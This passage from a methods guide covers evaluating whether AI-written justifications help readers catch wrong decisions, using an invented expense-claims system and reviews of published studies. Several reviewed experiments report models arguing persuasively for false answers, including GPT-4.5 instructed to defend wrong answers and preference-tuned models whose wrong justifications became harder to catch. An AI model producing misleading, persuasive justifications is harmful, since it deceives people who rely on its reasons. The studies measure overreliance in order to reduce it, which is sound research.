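- τ₁ to τ₄ are the thresholds. τ₀ is minus infinity and τ₅ is plus infinity.
- Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. It allows for the random variation in a person's answers.

The terms *u*, *v*, *w* and *s* are random effects. In the model, each follows a normal distribution centred on zero, and the software estimates its spread. People and claims both need such terms because the study includes only a sample of each.

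Suppose the thresholds are −1.8, −1.0, 0 and 1.2, and β is 0.35. The model then predicts these ratings from an average reader on an average claim:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | 4% | 12% | 34% | 38% | 12% |
| Version A | 2% | 7% | 27% | 44% | 20% |

Percentages are easier for a finance director to understand than a value of 0.35 on an unobserved scale. In this case, 64% of ratings would be 4 or 5 for version A, compared with 50% for version B.

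On the ordinary 1-to-5 scale, this is an advantage of about 0.3 points. How certain the developer can be of it depends on which random effects the analysis includes. The following intervals use plain averages, and the same assumptions about how much people and claims vary as the earlier power calculations:

| What the developer allows to vary | 95% interval for A's advantage |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all 240 comparisons count as independent) | 0.16 to 0.44 |
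| People | 0.09 to 0.51 |
| Claims | −0.02 to 0.62 |
| People and claims | −0.05 to 0.65 |

Allowing for variation between people supports a conclusion about employees in general, but only for these ten claims. When the developer also allows for variation between claims, the interval includes zero. The developer should therefore report, "On these ten claims, employees rated version A about 0.3 points higher (95% interval 0.1 to 0.5), but we do not know whether this would hold for other claims."

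Researchers don't always include terms for both raters and items. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) used an ordinal model that let average ratings and preferences between systems vary by participant and by question. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which compared advice from language models with advice from Reddit users, had a term for differences between posts but not between raters.

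With only 24 people and ten claims, the software sometimes fails to estimate all the random effects. The developer can then average each person's ten comparisons and analyse the 24 results, which gives the "people" row of the table. Averaging the 24 comparisons for each claim and analysing those ten results gives the "claims" row. If the two analyses lead to different conclusions, as they do here, the developer should say so.

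### Treating ratings as ordinary numbers

Researchers have argued for decades about whether it is acceptable to average ratings. Syiem and Velloso (2026) report in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that most researchers now agree that single questions need methods for ordered categories, but still disagree about scales that combine several questions. But in the 94 papers they examined from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, researchers used t-tests, which compare averages, 84 times to analyse ordinal ratings, and used the kind of ordinal regression described above only ten times.

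Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, found that treating ratings as numbers and averaging them can produce false differences, miss real ones or even reverse them. They add that there is no sure way to detect these errors from the averages alone.

Howcroft and Rieser used simulations to measure how many real differences averages miss. They fitted ordinal models to existing ratings of machine-written text, then used the results to simulate surveys in which one system was better by a known amount. The ordinal analysis always found the difference more often than averages did, and with 50 items it performed about as well as the analysis of averages with 100.

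This result probably overstates the benefit, because Howcroft and Rieser generated their data from an ordinal model, which guaranteed that the ordinal analysis made the right assumptions. Robitzsch (2023), in *To Check or Not to Check?*, makes this objection to similar simulations in factor analysis and calls their findings trivial. Robitzsch also argues that the bell curve assumed by the ordinal model is arbitrary. Another curve would space the thresholds differently, and nobody can observe which is right. Treating the steps between ratings as equal is also an assumption, but one that is easy to understand.

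With real ratings, the choice between the two methods often makes little difference. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) analysed viewers' ratings of captions with both methods and found the same significant effects in its main model. *Know Your Audience* (2024) found similar p-values with both for ratings of plain-language summaries. But the caption ratings did not cluster much at either end of the scale. The two methods are more likely to disagree when most ratings are 4s and 5s, as they may be for fluent justifications.

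Two common ways of avoiding the problem have their own faults. Syiem and Velloso point out that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, often considered safe for ordinal data, assumes equal steps between ratings because it subtracts one paired rating from the other before ranking the differences. The other method is to count 4s and 5s as "good" and all other ratings as "not good". *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials* cites a calculation that this increases the variance of the estimate by 25–50%, which is like discarding between a fifth and a third of the ratings.

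The developer in the example should use the ordinal model as the main analysis and check it against the averages. If the two agree, the developer can report the averages, which are easier for colleagues to understand. If they disagree, the developer should look at how the ratings are spread, because one version may be dividing opinion. The model above assumes that opinions vary equally for both versions, but software can relax this assumption. For a small panel, leaving out the differences between people and claims is usually a worse mistake than averaging the ratings. In the table of intervals, leaving them out more than halved the apparent uncertainty.

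### How far raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two people give the same answer, but some of that agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two people sort items into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two members of the finance team each check the same 100 justifications for false statements. Both pass 85, both fail five, and they disagree about ten, with each failing five that the other passed. They therefore agree on 90%. Each passes 90 justifications, so if they had decided at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = .44. If each had passed half the justifications and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would be .80. Kappa can therefore be low because nearly all the justifications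 are alike on the point being checked.

Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha, works with any number of raters and with missing answers. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Beyond correlation* (2024) explains that, for ordered ratings, it treats ratings of 1 and 4 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2.

The intraclass correlation treats ratings as numbers. In its most common form it is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items:

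variation between items / (variation between items + variation between raters + leftover variation)

Individual raters can disagree a lot while their average is reliable. If two individuals' ratings correlate at .20, the average ratings of two such panels of 24 people would correlate at .86. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only .22 for ratings of coherence, but a correlation of .96 between the results from two halves of the ratings. A developer should therefore report the agreement between individuals if the company will rely on one checker, and the reliability of the average if it will rely on the whole panel.

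Reporting how often raters come within one point of each other can make agreement look stronger than it is. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), two raters using a five-point scale were within one point of each other 82.7% of the time, but two people picking at random from 2, 3 and 4 would be that close 78% of the time. The raters agreed more than this comparison suggests, since their scores had a rank correlation of .518, but that is still only moderate agreement.

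Even a well-chosen statistic doesn't explain why people disagree. The developer has to find out, for example by repeating an item or asking people what they meant:

| What happened | Agreement | What the developer would find |
|---|---|---|
| Raters were careless | Low | People give a different answer when they see the same item again |
| The question was vague | Low | Each person's answers are consistent, but people explain the question differently |
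| Opinions really differ | Low | People understand the question alike, but some want detail and others want a short answer |
| Raters share a mistake | High | Nearly everyone calls a false justification accurate |

Raters may disagree because some were careless, because the question was vague, or because their opinions differ. Only carelessness is a reason to distrust them. A vague question needs rewriting. A real difference of opinion is a finding that an average would hide; for example, some employees may need the short text and others the detailed one.

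The shared mistake is the most dangerous because the statistics look excellent when most readers make it. In the invented company, 22 of 24 readers might agree that the justification for the £38 dinner is accurate, although it hides the missing receipt. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about combining several human and AI judges. Agreement between them can increase confidence in a finding, but it does not prove that any one judge is valid.

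### When the difference is not significant

Once the developer accounts for variation among both people and claims, A's advantage in the ratings is no longer significant. The advantage could still be as large as 0.65 points, so this result does not show that the versions are equally good. To show that one version is about as good as another, the developer has to rule out a difference large enough to matter.

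Suppose the company wants to shorten version A's justifications and would accept a drop of less than 10 percentage points in the share of decisions that employees judge correctly. The developer sets this 10-point margin before collecting any data. They then run one test for whether there is any drop, and another, the non-inferiority test, for whether the drop is smaller than the margin.

If each test is one-sided and uses a 5% threshold, the developer can read both results from a 90% interval. The short texts have caused a loss if the whole interval is above zero, and the loss is acceptable if the whole interval is below 10. This gives four possible verdicts:

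| Estimated loss | 90% interval | Loss above zero? | Loss below 10 points? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 5 to 19 | Yes | Not shown | There is a loss, and it may be too large |
| 4 points | 1 to 7 | Yes | Yes | There is a loss, but it is acceptable |
| 1 point | −4 to 6 | Not shown | Yes | Any loss is acceptable |
| 5 points | −5 to 15 | Not shown | Not shown | Inconclusive |

A developer who ran only the test against zero would report "no significant difference" for both the third and fourth results. But the fourth result is compatible with a loss of 15 points, so the company should not use it as a reason to shorten the texts.

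Baer and colleagues, who used this scheme for their highlighted curves, call the verdict in the top row a "meaningful reduction". That is a little too strong, because the true loss may still be smaller than the margin.

The margin should be based on the consequences of being wrong. Here, a loss of 10 points would mean employees misjudged one more decision in every ten, including some wrongful refusals that they would not contest. A margin of 30 points would make it easy to "show" that almost any text was good enough.

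Small panels can rarely rule out a modest loss in accuracy. If 70% of people judge a decision correctly with either text, and each person judges only one, the developer needs about 260 people per text for 80% power to rule out a 10-point loss.

### Testing many outcomes

A developer who measures clarity, trust, satisfaction and several other outcomes is more likely to find a difference that isn't there. With six unrelated outcomes and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. With 20 outcomes it is 64%. Related outcomes increase the risk less, because their false positives tend to occur together.

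Suppose the six p-values are .004, .009, .022, .04, .20 and .60. The number of differences the developer can announce depends on the correction:

| Method | Rule | Significant outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Compare every p-value with .05 | 4 |
| Bonferroni | Compare every p-value with .05 / 6 = .0083 | 1 |
| Holm | Compare the smallest with .05 / 6, the next with .05 / 5, and so on, and stop at the first failure | 2 |
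| Benjamini-Hochberg | Compare the smallest with .05 / 6, the next with 2 × .05 / 6, and so on, and accept everything up to the last success | 3 |

Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of reporting even one false difference to 5% or less. Holm is never worse at finding real differences, so the main reason to use Bonferroni is its simplicity. Benjamini-Hochberg is designed to keep false differences to an average of 5% of those reported, which suits a developer looking for differences to investigate further.

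It is often better to choose one main outcome in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. *When AI Gives Advice* followed a plan of this kind. It compared the sources of advice on many qualities without correcting the p-values, and described the comparisons as a way to generate hypotheses. Baer and colleagues did not correct their five planned comparisons either, on the grounds that each answered a separate question. Both approaches are reasonable if the researchers report every comparison, but not if they run twenty and report only the two that were statistically significant.

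### Deciding before seeing the data

Excluding participants can also lead a developer to find a difference by accident. Suppose the invented vote had been 16 to 8, which gives a p-value of .15. The developer then notices that three of the people who chose B finished quickly and removes them, which changes the vote to 16 to 5 and the p-value to .027. The developer may sincerely believe that these three were careless, but would probably not have checked their times if they had voted for A.

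Baer and colleagues wrote their exclusion rules beforehand. Anyone who failed a comprehension check twice left the study before the researchers assigned people to groups, so these departures could not favour one group. If a developer finds an unexpected reason to exclude somebody, the honest solution is to report the result with and without that person.

Preregistration means putting a dated plan on record before collecting data. For the invented survey, one page would be enough to state the main outcome, the number of people and claims, the exclusion rules, the exact test, any non-inferiority margin, and the correction for multiple outcomes. The developer can still explore the data afterwards but has to label those results as exploratory.

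A preregistered plan also makes it harder to leave out failures. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) tested whether AI could imitate people better when it had interviews with them than when it had only their demographics or a short description. It reports the preregistered tests as planned, including the one for economic games, where the prediction failed. But preregistration doesn't fix a badly designed study, because a developer can preregister a vague question and a biased sample.

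### Coding written comments

To count what people wrote, researchers sort the comments into categories, a process called coding. Baltes and colleagues distinguish closed coding, where the categories exist beforehand, from open coding, where they come from the comments. A developer looking for unexpected problems needs open coding, at least for a first reading.

Baer and colleagues did mostly closed coding. Two people separately sorted 200 answers about how the AI worked into "correct", "incorrect" and "none". They agreed on 173, or 86.5%, with a kappa of .745, and settled the other 27 by discussion. They noticed that some participants had described only the coloured highlighting and not the curve beneath it, so they added a category for this and went through all the answers again. This time they agreed on 97%, but kappa rose only to .841, because most answers did not belong in the new category,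 which made chance agreement high.

In the invented company, the two coders should not know which version a comment is about. They should also count people rather than comments, so that an employee who mentions the missing receipt four times counts once. If three of the 24 people mention it, the 95% interval for the share who would mention it is about 4% to 31%. The share who noticed the problem could be higher, since some people may have noticed it and written nothing.

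### The fake-review study

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* illustrates several of these points. Each of its 166 participants compared written reasons with highlighted words for six product reviews that an AI had labelled fake or genuine, on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written reasons much better).

| Outcome | Average answer | Standardised effect |
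|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Decision support | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

An effect of 0.8 is large by the usual conventions. All six results were significant after a Bonferroni correction, but the tests treated the 996 answers for each outcome as if they came from 996 different people. For satisfaction, this produced a 95% interval of 1.26 to 1.39. If each person's six answers were identical, which is the worst case, the study would have only 166 independent answers and the interval would be 1.17 to 1.49. That is still well above zero, so the mistake does not change the conclusion that people like these participants preferred the written reasons for these six reviews.

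However, six reviews are a very small sample of all product reviews. If the average preference varied between reviews with a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval for satisfaction would be roughly 0.8 to 1.9. The written reasons would still be preferred, but the size of that preference would be uncertain.

The study gives much weaker evidence about why the written explanations won. Its researchers had interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, and they instructed ChatGPT to use those clues in its explanations. They conclude that matching explanations to the way users think makes them more helpful. But the two kinds of explanation differed in almost every other way. The written reasons came as a tidy list under a heading. The highlighting came from a different AI system and appeared on a copy of the review without capital letters or punctuation. The researchers say that they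 chose highlighting because it is a common method for this task, and that they do not claim written reasons are better in general. That is fair, but to show that the interviews helped, they would have had to compare their explanations with ones that ChatGPT wrote without the interview findings.

The high score for decision support also shows only that participants felt helped. The AI had labelled all six reviews correctly, so nobody could have been misled into accepting a wrong label.

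Participants could have been misled by a bad reason for a correct label, though. One of the fake reviews was supposedly of an e-book from Amazon's Kindle Store. The reason given in the written explanation was that the review never mentioned the Kindle's screen or battery life, but a genuine review of a book wouldn't need to mention them. The paper averages the answers over all six reviews, so its readers cannot tell whether any participant noticed the mistake.

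## Testing whether justifications help people catch wrong answers

A test of error verifiability, unlike the fake-review study, has to include wrong answers. Panel members see some right answers and some wrong ones, half with a justification and half without, and say whether each is right. The researcher then calculates separately how often they accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones.

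The two figures have to stay separate because most systems are right most of the time. Suppose the invented company's system decides 90% of claims correctly, and a test with its employees gives these results:

| | Decision only | Decision and justification |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions that employees accept | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong decisions that employees accept | 50% | 80% |
| Correct verdicts overall, if 90% of decisions are right | 77% | 87.5% |
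| Correct verdicts overall, if 50% of decisions are right | 65% | 57.5% |

With the justification, the share of employees' verdicts that are correct rises from 77% to 87.5%, but they miss 80% of the wrong decisions instead of 50%. They have become more willing to accept any decision, which raises their score because nine in ten decisions are right. On difficult claims, where the system is right only half the time, the same change would lower their score. A developer who reports only the overall rise is presenting overreliance as an improvement.

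Accepting more right decisions still helps, because it prevents needless appeals. In every 100 claims, employees who see the justification accept about 13 more right decisions and three more wrong ones. If leaving a wrong decision in place does more than four or five times as much harm as a needless appeal, the company is better off without the justification.

### A balanced score

Zhu and colleagues designed a score that readers cannot raise simply by accepting everything. It starts with a baseline verdict on each answer, from a rater who sees only the question and the answer. This sorts the answers into four groups:

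- FP: wrong answers that the baseline rater accepted
- TN: wrong answers that the baseline rater rejected
- FN: right answers that the baseline rater rejected
- TP: right answers that the baseline rater accepted

For each group, the researcher finds the share of correct verdicts (*v*) among raters who also see the justification. The score is the average of the four shares:

*v*_bal = (*v*_FP + *v*_TN + *v*_FN + *v*_TP) / 4

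Here is how two readers might do on 100 of the invented company's decisions:

| Group | Decisions | Correct verdicts from a reader who accepts everything | Correct verdicts from a reader who uses the justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| TN | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| FN | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| TP | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Overall accuracy | | 90% | 90% |
| *v*_bal | | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Both readers make 90 correct decisions. The first scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, the same as someone who rejects everything or, on average, someone who tosses a coin. The second scores (0.50 + 1.00 + 0.70 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.79.

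The equal weights make the score unstable in a small study. The TN group has only four decisions, so changing one verdict there would move the score by 0.06. A score above 0.5 also doesn't prove that the justifications helped. If the people who saw the justifications knew the expense rule better than the baseline raters, they would correct many of the baseline mistakes without reading any reasons. The developer still has to compare similar people with and without the justifications.

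### The study with 19 students

Most of the scores that Zhu and colleagues report come from language models acting as raters. To check whether models were a reasonable substitute for people, they recruited 19 university students to judge a model's answers to 40 competition-level maths problems, ten from each group. Each student judged eight answers without the model's working and eight with it, and never saw the same problem twice. They had about three minutes per problem and could not use scratch paper or a calculator.

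The students were right 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% of the time with it. They made about 143 judgements in each condition, so the difference is about four answers. Assuming the judgements are independent, the 95% interval for the effect of showing the working runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 6. The paper presents the result as a sign that justifications can hurt, but the study is too small to show that. It does suggest that the working did not help these students much.

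The participants were unusually good at the task. To join the study, they had to pass a test that involved judging a model's worked answers and finding the faulty steps. People who can already catch most mistakes on their own have little to gain from a justification. A weaker panel would have more to gain, but might also be easier to mislead. The paper also gives only one accuracy figure for each condition, so readers can't tell whether seeing the working helped with right answers and did harm with wrong ones.

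A study of nineteen students is enough to try out the procedure and to show that people like them can catch many wrong answers unaided. It is too small to detect a modest effect of justifications, and it can't show how employees would judge expense claims.

The study also provides only weak support for replacing people with models. Agreement between students and model raters, measured by kappa, was .50 when both saw the justification. Without it, agreement was .48 if the models could reason before answering and .07 if they could not. The paper calls this high agreement. But half the answers were wrong, and with the justification the students were right 81% of the time and the models 85%. Assuming each was equally accurate on right and wrong answers, those rates would produce a kappa of about .43 even if their mistakes were unrelated. The agreement is therefore little evidence of whether the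 same texts mislead both.

### Training and model size

Subject to this limitation, the model raters' scores suggest that higher accuracy does not necessarily make a model's mistakes easier to spot. Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models through the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. One, Tulu 3.1, went from 32% to 88% correct on grade-school maths.

The verifiability score rose between the raw and the final model in all eight comparisons (two models on four sets of questions), by 0.05 to 0.13, although the paper says that verifiability changed little during this training. Nearly all of the gain came from raters becoming better at recognising right answers. They did not become consistently better at catching wrong ones, for which the average of the two groups changed by between −0.09 and +0.03.

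The stage that steers a model towards preferred answers seems to have made wrong answers harder to catch. Raters caught a smaller share of them after this stage in 14 of 16 comparisons (the two groups of wrong answers in each of the eight). Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes the reasons for wrong answers more convincing. That is plausible, but accuracy also usually rose at this stage, so the models may have stopped making obvious mistakes, leaving subtler ones that are harder to catch.

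The same problem affects their comparison of seven finished models. On grade-school maths, the small Llama 3.1 was right 78% of the time and scored 0.80 for verifiability, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and scored 0.57. With 200 questions, 96% accuracy leaves only about eight wrong answers, so DeepSeek-V3's verifiability score is imprecise. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception, as it was right on 90% of the competition problems and had the best verifiability score on them, at 0.83. Qwen3, one of the four models the paper treats as "frontier", was a version about as small as the three it calls small. All seven models are now old. A developer who upgrades to a more accurate model should run the test again instead of assuming that the justifications have got better or worse.

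### Explanations and sources

In a larger experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to real web pages, both, or neither. Participants never learned which answers were right.

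The last column of the table shows what people's overall accuracy would have been if Theta had been right 90% of the time:

| What people saw | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong | Overall, if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 69.2% |
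| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 74.2% |

Explanations would have raised overall accuracy by more than nine points while slightly reducing the number of wrong answers that people caught. That drop, from 21.8% to 17.2%, could be due to chance on its own. Combining the answers with and without sources gives clearer evidence. People agreed with 73.2% of wrong answers without an explanation and 79.9% with one (95% interval for the increase: about 2 to 11 points).

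People who read explanations without sources could not tell good ones from bad ones. Their average rating for the justification was 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown a difference.

Sources did better. Shown without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers and cut agreement with wrong ones by ten points. Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a link. When people did open one, they were correct on 37.0% of Theta's wrong answers, compared with 24.2% when they didn't. Those who clicked may already have been more careful. The links also led to relevant and mostly accurate pages, which a real system's links may not.

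The figures for wrong answers are worse than most systems would produce because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what people already believed. Even with no explanation, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, so the comparisons between rows are more useful than the percentages.

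### How far a bad argument can move people

Explanations also affected judgements in a study of common sense, where readers need no special knowledge. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 everyday questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote an argument for each answer and another against it. People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one argument or both. The study collected 3,000 ratings, five for each answer in each condition. These are the averages:

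| What people read | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.23 | 2.38 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 |
| Argument against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 |

An argument in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible, as expected, but it made right answers seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers begin to wonder whether something is obvious when somebody argues for it. However, the ratings without an argument came from an earlier study, so some of these changes may come from differences between the two groups of people. The effect of arguing for an answer rather than against it was close to a full point for both right and wrong answers, and this comparison does not depend on the earlier study.

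An ordinary justification is an argument for whatever answer the system gave. When people read such arguments, the gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.85 points to 1.04. Unless the drop is due to other differences between the two studies, the arguments made it harder for people to tell right answers from wrong ones.

More forceful explanations do not seem to improve decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student had passed a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter saw nothing else, and the others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each person made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether they had been right.

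Marusich and colleagues found that the type of explanation had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = .44) but did affect how often people followed the AI (p = .03). People who read explanations relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in reliance. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive texts made people worse at distinguishing correct predictions from incorrect ones.

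### When an assistant is wrong every time

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people stop trusting an assistant that keeps making mistakes. In the third, 420 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then received an assistant's advice on five of them. Half the students had text conversations with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, even if it was false. The other half saw only a one-line hint that named an answer.

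On the first four questions, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. The fifth was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and every assistant now argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it talked out of the right one:

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students told the correct answer after each question | Students not told |
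|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 48% and 38% is too uncertain to conclude that students trusted the worse assistant more. The two groups had only 97 students in total, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to 30 points. But students who weren't told the correct answers showed no sign of having learned to distrust an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row. The second experiment, which used questions the students were unsure about, gave the same result. An always-wrong assistant persuaded 89% of them and an always-right one persuaded 90%.

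Students who learned the correct answers became much more wary of the bad assistant. But they trusted the good one, so when it was wrong, two-thirds gave up a right answer they had been confident about. A system with a good record can therefore still cause serious overreliance when it fails.

The arguments mattered as well as the record. Across all groups, 42% of students abandoned the right answer on the fifth question after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line hint. Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were not protected by it, though people who said they enjoyed thinking hard were a little more resistant.

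The arguments in these experiments were meant to persuade, and the model could answer objections. A two-sentence justification for an expense system's unintended mistake will probably persuade fewer people. The students also had nothing to lose by being wrong, unlike an employee whose claim the system has refused. The experiments show how badly a model's arguments can mislead people, but a company would need its own test to find out how often its system's justifications mislead employees.

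### What helps readers catch mistakes

Explanations can also reduce overreliance, and one condition seems to be that they are easy to check. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found that people relied less on wrong predictions when the explanations were easier to work through. Drawing on the same study, Lim and colleagues write that people check an answer only when checking takes little enough effort. For example, a reader can check "The rule requires an itemised receipt; the attachment is a card slip" against the claim in a few seconds, but has to go back to the rule and the attachments to work out what "The claim is properly documented" means.

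Zhu and colleagues had a language model rewrite maths justifications in numbered steps, in a more formal style or in simpler language. On grade-school problems, every kind of rewriting lowered the verifiability score for all three models they tested, by up to 0.08. Rewriting the least confident answers to sound uncertain didn't help much either, because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

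Two methods that added new information did better. For maths, a model compared each answer with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to show where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim in the justification and attached a note to any that were false or that it could not verify, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. Only model raters have tested these methods, so their effect on people is unknown. A company that can afford to have the second method's stronger model check every justification might also do better to let that model make the decision.

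Readers can sometimes catch a mistake because the text contradicts itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one of Theta's responses included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had a contradiction like this. People still agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may account for the difference.

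The layout of the text may also affect how many errors readers catch. In the study by Lim and colleagues, readers found far more planted errors in plain step-by-step text than in the format they liked best. Each error was a wrong calculation or a false premise, which a reader can find by going through the steps. The missing receipt in the invented company's justification is harder to find because the text never mentions it.

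Discussion may help people who already know something about the subject. On the first four questions in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who were not told the correct answers discussed them with the assistant and accepted 81% of the true answers it argued for and 48% of the false ones. These figures count only cases where the assistant disagreed with the student. With one-line hints, they accepted 25% of the true answers and 32% of the false ones. The assistant's arguments made students easier to persuade in both cases, but more so when it was right. This result was exploratory and came from questions the students felt sure about. When they were unsure, arguments for true and false answers worked about equally well.

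Feedback helps people learn which systems to distrust, as the experiment with the always-wrong assistant showed. The invented company could tell employees how many appeals succeeded each month and what kinds of claim they concerned. This feedback would be slower and vaguer than the immediate corrections in the experiment, so it would probably have less effect. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, participants got a correction after every prediction, and explanations still did not make them more accurate.

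### A version for a small team

The hypothetical developer can run a useful test with 24 employees and 32 past claims. Finance works out the right decisions on a larger set of past claims, and the developer chooses 16 that the system got right and 16 that it got wrong. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, finance will have to check about 320 claims to find 16 mistakes. This is tedious, but it also lets the company estimate the system's error rate if the claims are a random sample.

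Real mistakes are better test cases than planted ones, because when a developer tells a model to defend a wrong decision, the resulting text may be more or less convincing than what employees would see in practice. If real mistakes are too scarce, the developer can add planted ones and report their results separately.

The developer divides the claims into four sets of eight, with four right decisions and four wrong ones in each, and assigns six employees at random to each booklet:

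| Booklet | Decision and justification | Decision only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims 1–8 | Claims 9–16 |
| 2 | Claims 9–16 | Claims 1–8 |
| 3 | Claims 17–24 | Claims 25–32 |
| 4 | Claims 25–32 | Claims 17–24 |

A computer shuffles the claims for each person. Everyone sees the rule, the claim and its attachments, and answers one question, "Is this decision right?" (Yes / No / I can't tell). They know from the instructions that some decisions are wrong, but not how many. Nobody gets feedback until the end. The developer decides beforehand how to count "I can't tell". For a wrong decision, it should probably count as a miss, because an employee who can't tell is unlikely to appeal.

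The test produces 96 verdicts for each combination of right or wrong decision, with or without the justification. The developer reports all four percentages, then recalculates overall accuracy using the system's real error rate. A small team can use the average of the accuracy on right decisions and the accuracy on wrong ones instead of the four-group score. This average is simpler and also gives 50% to somebody who accepts everything.

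Suppose employees catch 48 of the 96 wrong decisions without the justification and only 29 with it. The drop is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 33, so the company should not use the justification in its present form. If they catch 44 with it, the drop is 4 points and the interval runs from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 10, so the test doesn't show whether the justification helps or hurts. The test has 80% power only for a difference of about 20 points or more. These figures assume the verdicts are independent, so the developer should check them with a mixed-effects model.

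The study should count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately. Few employees look for mistakes in an approval, so wrongful approvals are left mainly to the finance team to catch. The 16 wrong decisions include only eight of each kind, which makes each result imprecise, so a company that cares mostly about refusals should test only refusals.

The test probably makes people look more vigilant than they are. Half the decisions are wrong, far more than employees would meet in practice, and participants know that their job is to check them. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT on a video call before their main experiment, the participants opened sources about 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The tasks differed in other ways, but having someone in the room may also make the invented panel check more. Employees who miss most of the wrong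 decisions even under these conditions are unlikely to do better at their desks. If they catch most of them, the company still needs to find out how many wrongful refusals employees appeal in practice.

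## Surveys about moral justifications

The test with 32 claims works only because finance can say which decisions were right. Suppose the invented company lets the system advise on requests the expense rule does not cover. An employee who worked until midnight took a £60 taxi home, although the night bus was still running, and asks the company to pay. The system recommends refusing because a cheaper way home was available. Finance can check the fare and the timetable, but nobody has an answer key for whether refusing is fair.

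A panel can still report whether its members accept the recommendation, how good they find the reasons, and how much they disagree. But the developer can no longer count the wrong answers that people catch, and so cannot measure overreliance. The developer also cannot pick experts by testing them on cases with known answers. Even if most people accept the recommendation, it may be bad advice that they like.

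### What can still be checked

Some parts of a moral justification are true or false, such as when the last bus leaves. Experts can also judge how thorough the reasoning is without agreeing on the verdict. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion can be a consideration that a good answer should mention, which for the taxi might be the employee's safety at midnight or how the company has treated similar requests. To check that the criteria did not favour one conclusion, other experts wrote strong arguments for opposite sides of 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1.

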